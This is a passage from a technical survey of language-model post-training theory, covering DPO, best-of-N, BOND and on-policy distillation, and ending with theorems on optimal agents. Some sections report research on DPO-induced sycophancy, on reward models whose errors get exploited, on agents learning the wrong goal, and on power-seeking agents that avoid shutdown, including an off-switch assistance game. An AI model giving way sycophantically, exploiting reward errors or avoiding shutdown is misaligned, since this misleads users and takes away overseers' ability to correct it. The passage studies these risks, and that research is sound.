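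Meta followed similar advice when it trained Llama 3. In each of the six rounds, it trained with DPO mainly on the most recent preference data, collected with the best models from earlier rounds. Xiong and colleagues note that Anthropic and Meta had already been collecting comparisons of responses from fresh models roughly weekly for RLHF. These developers report collecting new data, but they do not report using a formal measure of uncertainty to choose responses.

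Training DPO on fresh data does not make it equivalent to reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues study online DPO with a sampler that mixes two kinds of response pairs. In some pairs, both responses come from the current policy. In the others, one response comes from an exaggerated version of the policy and the other from a version closer to the reference. With this sampler, each gradient step approximates a step on the true KL-regularized objective, but the approximation gets worse when rewards vary widely or the policy fits them badly. In experiments with rewards multiplied by 0.4, 1 and 4, RLHF's advantage over online DPO grew with the scale, as their theorem predicts.

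### When a network can't represent the answer

The equivalence of RLHF and DPO also depends on realizability, which rarely holds exactly. Shi and colleagues drop it while keeping unlimited data and perfect optimization, and find that the winner depends on which network is too limited:

| | Reward network can represent the true reward | Reward network can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network can represent the best policy | Same result | DPO at least as good |
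| Policy network can't | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

When the reward network is too simple but the policy network is not, two-stage RLHF loses information when it trains the reward network, while DPO learns the best policy directly from the comparisons. When only the policy network is too simple, RLHF finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO finds the policy that best predicts the comparisons, which may be a different one, and drawing fresh samples doesn't always eliminate the difference. When both networks are limited in exactly the same way, the two methods perform equally well, though online DPO can outperform both.

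Shi and colleagues tested these cases on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using another model's scores as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half its layers and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better when only the policy was weakened, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was. With both weakened, DPO did better, which they attribute to the reward model being the weaker of the two. They explain older comparisons the same way, noting for example that Rafailov and colleagues used a small, briefly trained reward model when they found that DPO beat PPO.

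Current developers probably fall in the last cell of the table, where the theory predicts no winner, though Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has the harder function to learn. A reward model scores a finished answer, while a DPO policy must assign each token a value that depends on how the reference policy would continue. Suppose that after a certain first token, the reference policy writes an answer with reward 2 in 10% of cases and reward 0 in the rest. At β = 1, the correct value of that token is log(0.9 + 0.1 · e²), or 0.49. The policy has to learn this number, which depends on both the rewards and the reference policy's probabilities, while the reward model only has to learn the rewards 2 and 0.

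This can require more data. In a two-token task where only k of d features affect the first token's part of the reward, Shi and colleagues prove that a reward model's squared error can shrink like k · log(d)/n, where n is the number of comparisons, while DPO's shrinks only like d/n. They cite estimates that k is 4.2% to 7.5% of d in real reward models. With 4,096 features and equal constants in the two rates, DPO would need 1.6 to 2.9 times as many comparisons to reach the same error. However, they prove the faster rate for an estimator that is impractical to compute. For their practical estimator, the guaranteed error is larger than DPO's in the range where the lower bound on DPO applies. Still, when they trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the reward model learned preferences better than DPO did, and its lead was larger with less data.

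### Olmo 3's strong and weak teachers

The preference data for Olmo 3's reasoning models satisfy hardly any of these assumptions. Ettinger and colleagues took up to 200,000 prompts and had Qwen3 32B write the chosen response to each and Qwen3 0.6B write the rejected one. No person or AI judge compared the answers, and none of the answers came from the model in training. They filtered the chosen responses but not the rejected ones, reasoning that a wrong answer may provide a useful contrast.

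Their loss is not standard DPO either. It divides each log-ratio by the length of the response:

−log σ((β/|A|) · log(π_θ(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)) − (β/|B|) · log(π_θ(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)))

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of tokens and β is 5. This form came from Tülu 3, an earlier open recipe. It keeps long answers from dominating. If each token's log-probability changes by 0.01, the total changes by 1 for a 100-token answer and by 100 for a 10,000-token piece of reasoning.

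The derivation of DPO doesn't support this change. Repeating it with the new loss gives the optimum

π_ref(y|x) · exp(|y| · (r(x, y) − c(x)) / β)

where c(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy now maximizes the reward above that constant multiplied by the answer's length. With β = 5, suppose two answers both have rewards 0.05 above the constant. A 100-token answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as before, and a 1,000-token answer 22,000 times. So the variant may train more stably, but it is not a better way of solving the original problem.

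Ettinger and colleagues show that the pairs teach something the chosen responses alone do not. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter development model on those responses lowered its average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, although the teacher that wrote them scores 83.2. DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. They also ran reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps with and without DPO beforehand:

| Training | Average | Competition math (AIME 2025) | Science (GPQA) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Precise instructions (IFEval) |
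|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.1 | 57.6 | 45.8 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| + DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 48.6 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| + RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 42.7 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| + DPO, then RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 50.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO alone had a higher average than reinforcement learning alone, and combining them gave the highest average. Each row is a single run, so differences of about a point may be noise. DPO also raised Pass@32 on AIME problems, which suggests it did more than sharpen existing abilities.

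The size of the contrast between the chosen and rejected answers matters. For the chat version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues first tried to improve an older pipeline, in which GPT models pick the better answer, with a newer judge and stronger answering models. The average score didn't improve. It was 55.4, compared with 55.5 for the old data, probably because nearly all the answers were now good. The average rose to 57.4 when they made sure the pool included weak models and always rejected the worst answer. Adding pairs of answers from a strong and a weak Qwen model raised it to 60.4.

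### Why a contrast between teachers can help

Geng and colleagues hypothesize that a model can improve by learning the difference between two responses even when both are worse than what it already writes, which they call delta learning. In one test, they removed from a preference dataset all responses by models about as strong as, or stronger than, the Llama 3 models they were training. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the remaining chosen responses lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the remaining pairs raised it to 64.5. In a larger test, they matched Tülu 3's results with pairs from two Qwen models of 3 and 1.5 billion parameters. Tülu 3 had used much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgments.

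The mathematics of DPO suggests why this works. Let p_strong and p_weak be the probabilities the two teachers give a response. Shown one response from each, an observer who knew these probabilities could use Bayes' rule to work out which came from the strong teacher:

P(A is from the strong teacher) = σ(log(p_strong(A) / p_weak(A)) − log(p_strong(B) / p_weak(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with log(p_strong/p_weak) as the reward. The assumption that is doubtful for human raters therefore holds exactly for these pairs, but the reward measures how typical a response is of the strong teacher compared with the weak one. Standard DPO with perfect coverage and optimization would then make each response's probability proportional to

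π_ref(y|x) · (p_strong(y|x) / p_weak(y|x))^(1/β)

Suppose the student solves 60% of problems, the strong teacher 30% and the weak one 10%, and responses differ only in whether they are right. At β = 1, right answers get a weight of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and wrong ones 0.4 × 0.7/0.9 = 0.31, so the student would rise to 85%. Imitating the strong teacher would lower it to 30%. Geng and colleagues prove a related result for logistic regression, that learning from the difference between two teachers improves an already strong student with high probability, even if each teacher is misleading on its own.

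Real gains are much smaller than in this example, and developers don't try to reach the optimum. If the strong teacher gives a response three times as often as the weak one, the formula at β = 0.1 would multiply that response's weight by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Ettinger and colleagues make one pass over the data and tune the number of pairs. Scores on chat and logic benchmarks stopped improving or fell beyond 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while competition math was still improving. In practice, the amount of training limits how far the policy moves, whereas in the theory β sets that limit.

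Other groups have found both support and exceptions. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports that on reasoning tasks, DPO on pairs from a much weaker model did about as well as DPO on pairs from DeepSeek-R1, even though fine-tuning on the weaker model's answers hurt. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), training on pairs from search models with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters lowered a stronger student's score on a question-answering benchmark by 1.3 points. Among the reasoning pairs where a check against known answers could identify the better response, the larger model had written it only about two-thirds of the time, so model size was a noisy label for quality.

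*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing Olmo 3's preference pairs to train a mixture-of-experts model. DPO converged, but the model scored lower than it had before DPO. The same recipe worked on a dense model. Turning off the two mechanisms that balance the load between experts solved the problem, and no theorem about DPO includes either mechanism.

### Sycophancy from neutral data

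The argument from Bayes' rule applies to every difference between the teachers, including unwanted ones. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured one of these, sycophantic agreement, in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Olmo 3. After each training stage, they asked the model 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then used 11 different challenges, such as "Are you sure?". The model abandoned its correct answer in 12% of cases after supervised fine-tuning and in 32% after DPO. The rate stayed about the same through reinforcement learning.

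Most of the increase came from pairs written by the two Qwen models. Qwen3 32B gives in to such challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Training only on their pairs produced a rate of 35%, and training with the chosen and rejected labels swapped produced a rate of 0.6%. Blank and colleagues then trained 15 students with different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates, the quantity suggested by the Bayes argument, explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

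The training data contain almost no conversations of this kind. Only 4% of the pairs have more than one turn, and a user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs. Chosen responses agreed with the user's stated view slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% compared with 6.4%). The formula for the optimum covers only prompts like those in the data, so explaining why the habit spread to conversations that the data lack requires knowing how the network generalizes.

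Six other objectives that learn from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, while fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase. Blank and colleagues also removed the 60,000 pairs that a leading attribution method ranked as most responsible for the increase, but this had little effect. About 75,000 pairs are enough to produce all of it, so a developer could discard over 70% of the data and still see the full increase.

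The choice of teachers did matter. Tülu 3's original pairs, which came from a large pool of models with GPT-4o as judge, slightly lowered sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues used the strong and the weak Qwen model to rewrite the responses to the same prompts, the student's rate of sycophancy more than doubled. They suggest choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy or drawing on many models. They tested only students with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one form of sycophancy, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown. Because each pair looks harmless by itself, a developer is more likely to find such a trait by testing the teachers than by reading the data.

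## Rejection sampling, best-of-N and distillation

Theory describes best-of-N more exactly than any other method that developers report using. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring of N responses without changing the network's weights. PPO, GRPO and DPO all change the weights, and most of the difficulty in analyzing them comes from how those changes interact.

### Best-of-N with a perfect score

If the model gives a best response with probability p, then N independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, so best-of-N succeeds with probability

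1 − (1 − p)^N

In the wine stain example, p is 0.05 for the excellent answer. Best-of-64 returns it 96.2% of the time, and 90 samples are enough for 99%.

When a model gets N attempts at each of many prompts, the hard prompts cause most of the failures. If each attempt at a prompt succeeds with probability p, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, which is never more than 1/(pN). Huang and colleagues therefore bound the average failure rate by C/N, where C is the base model's response coverage, the average of 1/p over prompts. About C/ε samples per prompt are thus enough for a failure rate of ε. For example, if the model succeeds 50% of the time on one prompt and 1% of the time on another, C is 51. An average failure rate of 1% then takes about 390 samples per prompt, while the bound gives 5,100. The bound is too high by a factor of 13, but it is much less loose than the policy-gradient bounds.

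Best-of-N also stays fairly close to the model it samples from. Its KL divergence from that model is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

or 3.17 for N = 64. Earlier work, including that of Gao and colleagues, treated this expression as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that it is only an upper bound. In the wine stain example, the true divergence at N = 64 is 2.78. It can never exceed log 20, or 3.00, because a policy that always gives the excellent answer has nowhere further to go, whereas the expression keeps growing and reaches 5.9 at N = 1,000. The two nearly agree when every single response is so rare that N samples hardly ever contain a repeat, as is usual for long answers.

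In this example, best-of-64 has an average reward of 1.96. The KL-regularized optimum, which by definition has the highest average reward for its divergence, also reaches about 1.96 at a divergence of 2.78. Solving the regularized problem exactly would therefore add almost no reward here, but it would avoid having to generate 64 responses for every answer returned.

### When the score is wrong

These results assume that the score is the true reward. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, drop that assumption. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the base model's responses, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The authors compare best-of-N with any better policy one might hope to match. Up to constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of that policy by at most

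C/N + √N · ε

Here C, a form of data coverage, is the ratio of the better policy's probabilities to the base model's, averaged over the better policy's responses. The first term, the risk of not drawing a good response, shrinks as N grows. The second, the risk of drawing a bad response that the reward model overrates, grows with N. If the reward model's errors are confined to one response in N, each can be as large as √N · ε without changing the average squared error, and N samples will include such a response about 63% of the time. With ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.08 at N = 64 and 1, the whole range of rewards, at N = 10,000. For each N, there is a problem on which the harm is about this large.

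With C = 20 and ε = 0.01, the best choice of N is about 160, which gives a shortfall of order 0.13. The lower bound for any method with the same information is of order √C · ε, or 0.045, so best-of-N can fall short of the best achievable result even with the best N. Best-of-N nearly reaches that bound if the better policy's largest probability ratio is close to its average ratio. This happens when answers are either right or wrong and the better policy gives the right answers in the same relative proportions as the base model.

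The corrected algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each response a weight of

max(0, (score − λ)/β)

The algorithm draws N responses and finds the threshold λ at which their average weight is 1. It then considers the responses one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. The weights solve the problem of maximizing reward with a chi-squared penalty, the kind that Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed for DPO.

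In the wine stain example with β = 0.1, λ is 0.83, and the algorithm returns the excellent answer 58% of the time, the passable one 42% of the time and the vague one never. If the model also writes a worthless response once in a million attempts, and the reward model scores that response at 3, best-of-N with a million samples returns it 63% of the time. The corrected algorithm returns it about twice in 100,000 answers, however many samples it draws.

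Huang, Block and colleagues prove that with the right β, this algorithm's shortfall is of order √C · ε, and that extra samples don't weaken the guarantee. In the example above, the algorithm would need about 450 samples. But the right β depends on C and ε, which a developer doesn't know.

They tested both methods on Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, using 8,192 samples per problem. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy from the base model:

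| Reward model | School math, best-of-N | School math, corrected | Harder math, best-of-N | Harder math, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N did worse on school math than taking a single sample, and the correction removed that loss. Most other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison favors the corrected method, which uses the best β found for each case, while N is fixed for both methods. Answers were scored only as right or wrong, so in theory the two methods should differ little, and a fairer test would use graded rewards.

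### Turning the kept responses into training data

A developer can avoid generating N responses to every question by fine-tuning the model on the selected responses, as Meta did for Llama 2 and Llama 3. Xiong, Yao and colleagues call this procedure RAFT in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025). They repeat it in rounds, using each updated model to generate the next batch of responses.

If fine-tuning reproduced the distribution of kept responses exactly, each round would multiply the effective number of samples by N. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that running best-of-N on a model that already imitates best-of-N is equivalent to running best-of-N² on the original model. With N = 4 and an initial success rate of 5%, the model would succeed 18.5% of the time after one round, 56% after two and 96.2% after three. Three rounds of best-of-4 would match one round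 of best-of-64. The best response would also become more likely in every round. In the example where REINFORCE lowers its probability from 17% to 0.7%, one exact round of best-of-4 raises it to 52%.

Actual fine-tuning is inexact, and the C/N guarantee holds only for samples from the base model. When every response to a hard prompt is wrong, a pass-or-fail filter keeps none of them, and training on other prompts may make correct responses to that prompt even rarer. The original C then no longer describes the model that generates the next batch.

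The amount of training per round also matters. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) treats RAFT as a special case of REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0. A single gradient step on all the correct responses is, on average, a REINFORCE step. Training to convergence on a large enough batch would instead give the old model's distribution restricted to correct responses. Taking a few steps per batch falls between these two cases, so neither theory fully applies.

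Repeated rounds amplify reward errors as well as successes. Three exact rounds of best-of-64 amount to best-of-262,144. With ε = 0.01, the harmful term in the bound then grows from 0.08 to about 5, far beyond the range of possible rewards. Keeping N small in each round therefore gives no lasting protection against reward errors. Collecting new comparisons in every round, as Meta did for Llama 3, can correct the reward model's errors on the new model's responses.

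Xiong and colleagues compared RAFT with other methods on math problems, drawing new responses at every iteration and tuning each method separately. The scores are average accuracies on three benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | Not reported |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
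| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratios and clipping to RAFT. It came within a point of GRPO's score on both models while training only on correct responses. RAFT with the ratios but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT.

RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations. Then its outputs lost much of their variety, its progress slowed and GRPO overtook it. An exact fit to the correct responses would keep them in their original proportions. But with only four samples per prompt, whichever correct response is sampled becomes more likely in the next round, so variety can fall by chance. Wrong responses seem to help GRPO mainly by slowing this loss of variety.

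Xiong and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's lead over REINFORCE to the fact that GRPO ignores prompts on which every response is wrong. Their version of REINFORCE gives each wrong response a reward of −1, so training on these prompts pushes down the probability of every response the model sampled. Removing the prompts produced the largest gain. This can't be the whole explanation, because subtracting the group's average reward also gives those prompts zero weight, yet that change alone did not raise the reward in their experiments.

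### BOND

Sessa and colleagues start from a formula for the distribution that best-of-N produces. When repeated responses and tied scores are negligible, it is

π_BoN(y|x) = N · π_ref(y|x) · q(y)^(N−1)

where q(y) is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than y. This has the same form as the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective, with log q(y) as the reward and β = 1/(N − 1). Choosing N = 64 is therefore the same as choosing a β of about 0.016 for this particular reward.

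The reward depends only on how responses rank, so rescaling the scores doesn't change it. It also penalizes bad responses more than it favors excellent ones: log q rises by 3.9 from the 1st percentile to the median, but by only 0.7 from the median to the 99th percentile. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these properties make BOND more resistant to reward hacking, but they can't help when the reward model ranks a worthless response first.

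To train a policy toward this distribution, BOND minimizes a weighted sum of two divergences:

(1 − w) · KL(π_BoN ‖ π) + w · KL(π ‖ π_BoN)

Minimizing the first divergence by gradient descent is ordinary fine-tuning on best-of-N responses, the same update as in rejection sampling. The gradient of the second divergence is a policy gradient with log q as the reward and a KL penalty. The algorithm estimates q by sampling other responses to the same prompt and counting how many score lower. In a summarization experiment with N = 8, weighting the two divergences equally lowered both, while training on either one alone left the other high.

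When N is large, sampling from the target takes a lot of compute, and the target is sensitive to errors in q. BOND therefore uses a small N, such as 2, and periodically replaces the reference with the current policy, much like the reference resets that Huang and colleagues analyze. If each round were exact, ten rounds with N = 2 would match best-of-1,024 sampling from the original reference.

Google used an improved version of BOND for Gemma 3, but Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) doesn't describe the improvements or give N, so it is unclear how closely the released models follow the formula for π_BoN.

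### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation, which produces the final weights of DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, works as follows:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes a response.
2. A teacher reads that response and, at each position, computes its own probabilities for the next token. It doesn't write anything itself.
3. The loss at each position is the KL divergence of the student's next-token distribution from the teacher's.
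4. A gradient step reduces the loss, and the updated student writes new responses.

In symbols, the loss at one position is

KL(π_student ‖ π_teacher) = Σ π_student(a) · log(π_student(a) / π_teacher(a))

where the sum is over every token a in the vocabulary. This is called the reverse KL because the average is over the student's probabilities, so the student pays most for tokens it favors and the teacher considers unlikely. With several teachers, *DeepSeek-V4* gives each one a weight and adds up the losses.

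On-policy distillation gives each token its own signal, whereas GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit. Z.ai has also needed finer credit in reinforcement learning. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026), the company moved from group comparisons back to PPO with a critic for GLM-5.2 because of long agent tasks.

A version of the loss that needs fewer computing resources uses only the token the student sampled, with log(π_teacher/π_student) for that token as the advantage in a policy-gradient update. DeepSeek rejected this version because its gradients are noisy and often make training unstable. Suppose the student gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the teacher gives each 50%. Summing over the vocabulary always gives the true divergence, 0.37. The single-token estimate is 0.59 nine times out of ten and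 −1.61 otherwise, so its standard deviation, 0.66, is nearly twice the divergence it estimates.

The sum covers DeepSeek's whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, so storing a teacher's output for a million-token text would take over 100 billion numbers. DeepSeek instead stores only the teacher's last internal representation at each position and recomputes the full distribution when it is needed to train the student. It also sorts the training samples by teacher, so that only one teacher's output layer has to be in a processor's memory at a time.

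*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains another weakness of single-token updates, which is that suppressing a bad token doesn't indicate what should replace it. In the table below, the teacher strongly prefers token Z, which the student almost never writes. The last three columns show how hard each update pushes on a token's logit, the number that the softmax turns into a probability.

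| Token | Student | Teacher | After sampling X | Reverse KL, full vocabulary | Forward KL, full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 5% | −0.289 | −0.205 | −0.850 |
| Y | 9.9% | 5% | +0.286 | +0.196 | −0.049 |
| Z | 0.1% | 90% | +0.003 | +0.009 | +0.899 |

After the student samples X, the update pushes almost entirely toward Y, to which the teacher gives no more probability than X. The full-vocabulary reverse KL does only slightly better. It averages the single-token updates, which removes their noise, but it still weights each token by the student's probability. The forward KL averages over the teacher's probabilities instead, so it pushes directly toward Z. Some of the methods in Song and Zheng's survey add forward guidance for this reason. DeepSeek's loss does not include it, which makes the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning before this stage more important. Distillation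 on the student's own text is slow to teach behaviors the student rarely produces, which is a milder form of the barrier that policy gradients face.

### What theory says about the student

Classical RLHF theory barely addresses this final stage. Minimizing the reverse KL over whole responses is equivalent to solving the KL-regularized problem with β = 1 and a reward of log(π_teacher/π_ref). The optimum is the teacher, provided the student can represent it. The loss includes neither human preferences nor correct answers, so any guarantee about them has to come from the teacher.

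Such a guarantee can in principle be extended from teacher to student, but the standard bound requires a very close match. By Pinsker's inequality, their success rates differ by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence summed over the whole response. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 5 percentage points this way requires a sum of at most 0.005, or an average of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per token for a 10,000-token response. Real students may do well with far larger divergences, since many differences are only in wording, but KL divergence counts these as well as mistakes in reasoning.

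Imitation learning explains why the student should write the text it trains on. As Song and Zheng recount, a learner that makes errors at rate ε on an expert's demonstrations can accumulate a loss of order εT² over T steps, because one mistake leads it into situations the demonstrations never covered. Querying the expert in the situations the learner reaches can reduce this to order εT. This improvement requires an expert who can recover from the learner's mistakes, and a teacher model given a confused, half-finished proof may have no good way to continue it.

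Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, analyze what happens when this condition fails. They describe training in the limit of very small steps and derive an exact expression for the size of an update:

‖update‖² = pressure × accessibility × coherence

Pressure is the average squared size of the changes implied by the teacher's outputs. Accessibility measures how strongly the student's parameters respond to those changes, and coherence measures how well the gradients agree across positions. If the gradients cancel, coherence is near zero and the student barely changes, however much it differs from the teacher.

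This helps explain why students in earlier experiments could learn less from a stronger teacher. Students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved substantially when they learned from versions of themselves that had gone through reinforcement learning, but gained little from larger models in the same family that scored higher on benchmarks. The training signal from the reinforcement-learned teachers was strongest at the openings of sentences and at points where the reasoning changes direction, while the signal from the larger models was strongest at digits and technical content.

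An update can also bring the student closer to the teacher at one position but make its writing worse elsewhere, because all predictions share the same weights. The student may drift into text it can't continue sensibly, which the teacher then has to grade. Hong and colleagues found that fine-tuning on teacher-written responses beforehand can prevent this, even when it hardly raises accuracy by itself. Their equations describe individual updates and how their effects spread, but don't guarantee that training ends with a good student.

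*On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a teacher's ability the student acquires. In a synthetic task, a small teacher was trained with reinforcement learning to solve problems with 11 to 14 steps. Its student acquired 93% to 96% of the teacher's improvement on these problems, but only 76% to 86% on problems with 15 to 17 steps.

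With Qwen3-8B as the student, distillation on math data reached 96% to 103% of the teachers' scores on tests similar to the training data. On harder competition problems, students scored 2% to 16% lower than before distillation. Even distilling from Qwen3-32B, which generally outperformed the student on those problems, lowered the student's score by 3.7%.

The way Wang and colleagues divided benchmarks into similar and different exaggerates part of this result. They counted a benchmark as similar only if all three of their reinforcement-learned teachers kept at least 97% of the base model's score on it, so on every different benchmark at least one teacher had already lost more than 3% of that score. Their training data were also much narrower than a developer's would be, and combining broader data with a stronger teacher eliminated the losses.

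Other results in the paper support the design that DeepSeek chose. Students of several teachers lost 11.2 points on the harder problems, while models that learned the same domains in one mixed reinforcement learning stage lost 15.7. But skills that a student learned from separate teachers did not reliably combine, and a developer who tested each domain separately would miss this. One student improved on coding and on long documents but did no better than its starting model on code questions about long documents, although both of its teachers did.

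## Theorems about optimal agents and the behavior of trained models

The guarantees described so far limit how far a policy's expected reward can fall below the maximum. Even if one held exactly for a deployed model, it would not establish how often the model does serious harm or how it behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Some alignment theorists approach such questions by working out what a perfectly optimal agent would do.

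### What a small shortfall allows

Suppose a harmful response earns 10 fewer units of reward than a good one. A policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of optimal may still give a harmful response to one prompt in 1,000, which is 1,000 harmful responses a day for a service that answers a million prompts daily. These responses could all be to one kind of prompt. If 0.1% of prompts ask about drug doses, the policy could answer all of them harmfully and still be within 0.01 of optimal.

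A guarantee of at most one harmful response in a million would require a shortfall of 0.00001. In Zhu and colleagues' theorem, the number of comparisons grows with the inverse square of the shortfall, so this guarantee takes a million times as many comparisons as a shortfall of 0.01. A developer could instead set the penalty for harm at 10,000 points, but the theorem also has a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Such a large penalty would also be hard to infer from human comparisons, because raters already reject a response that is 10 points worse almost every time.

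The bounds also average over prompts from a fixed distribution. If no prompt is more than 50 times as common in deployment as in training, a shortfall of 0.01 in training can grow to at most 0.5 in deployment. The bounds don't limit the shortfall on prompts that never occur in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run right. Running right and looking for the coin earn the same reward on every training level, so a proof that training reaches the maximum reward doesn't show which one the agent will learn.

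### Why optimal agents tend to seek power

The best-known theorem about optimal agents comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They work with finite MDPs and define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total reward of the best policy starting in state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent gets regardless of what it does next, and E averages over possible reward functions. If every state's reward is an independent draw between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state in which the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws.

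The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown or continue, and continuing lets it choose among three other final states. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four final states. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them, and another state does in the other 18. An agent that cares only about its final state therefore avoids shutdown under three quarters of the assignments, whatever the four rewards are. Turner and colleagues prove that such tendencies arise whenever the options after one action include a copy of the options after another.

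An action that leads to a state with more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first move is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, because going to the more powerful state can be a detour.

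A larger difficulty is that the theorem covers "most reward functions", which may not include the ones developers use. In text generation, ending the answer now leads to one final text, while continuing can lead to an enormous number of them. By the same symmetry, most ways of assigning rewards to final texts make it optimal to keep writing. Chatbots do stop, because developers reward answers that people find useful, and such rewards are very unusual among all possible assignments. The states in this MDP are also only texts, so applying the theorem to a model avoiding shutdown would require an MDP that includes the computers the model runs on and the people who control them.

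### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and colleagues left extending their argument from optimal policies to learned ones for future work. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli showed that the argument needs only a "retargetable" agent, one whose choices change to match when the rewards of outcomes are swapped. In the example with four final states, any rule that depends only on the rewards and otherwise treats the states alike, even one that often makes mistakes, ends in shutdown a quarter of the time on average over the 24 reward assignments.

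A model that starts from pretraining favors some states over others. Suppose the rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the reference policy accepts shutdown 97% of the time and picks each of the other three states 1% of the time. With a KL penalty weight of β = 1, the KL-regularized optimum accepts shutdown at least 94% of the time under all 24 ways of assigning the rewards to the states. At β = 0.05, it accepts shutdown at most 11% of the time whenever another state has a higher reward. The symmetry argument thus becomes relevant when training is strong enough to override the base model's tendencies. Developers who drop the KL penalty remove one thing that preserves them.

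Krakovna and Kramar gave a version of these theorems for trained agents in 2023. They assume that the agent has learned some goal consistent with its training rewards, and prove that it will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This addresses the coin problem, where several goals fit the same training data. However, the proof assumes that training produces an agent with a goal, and that many of the goals that fit the data are about equally likely.

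A theorem can also assume that an agent performs well, without assuming that it is optimal. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) describes a 2025 theorem of this kind by Richens and colleagues. By this theorem, an agent that performs well enough on every goal in a varied enough set of multi-step tasks must contain a good estimate of how its actions change the environment. The premise concerns the agent's behavior, whatever algorithm trained it, so the theorem could in principle apply to a language model. But it covers deterministic policies in fully observed environments, whereas language models usually sample their tokens and see only part of the world they act on.

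### Assistance games

An assistance game is a problem designed so that its optimal solution is safe. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016. A person and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act.

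Their 2017 analysis of an off switch shows why this might help. Suppose the machine assigns a 60% probability to an action being worth +10 to the person and a 40% probability to it being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Letting the person decide is worth 6 if the person knows the true value and permits the action only when it is good. Deferring is still worth 4 if the person decides wrongly 20% of the time. But if the machine is 99% sure that the action is good, deferring is better than acting only if the person errs less than 1% of the time. The safety of the solution therefore depends on the machine staying uncertain and having an accurate model of human error.

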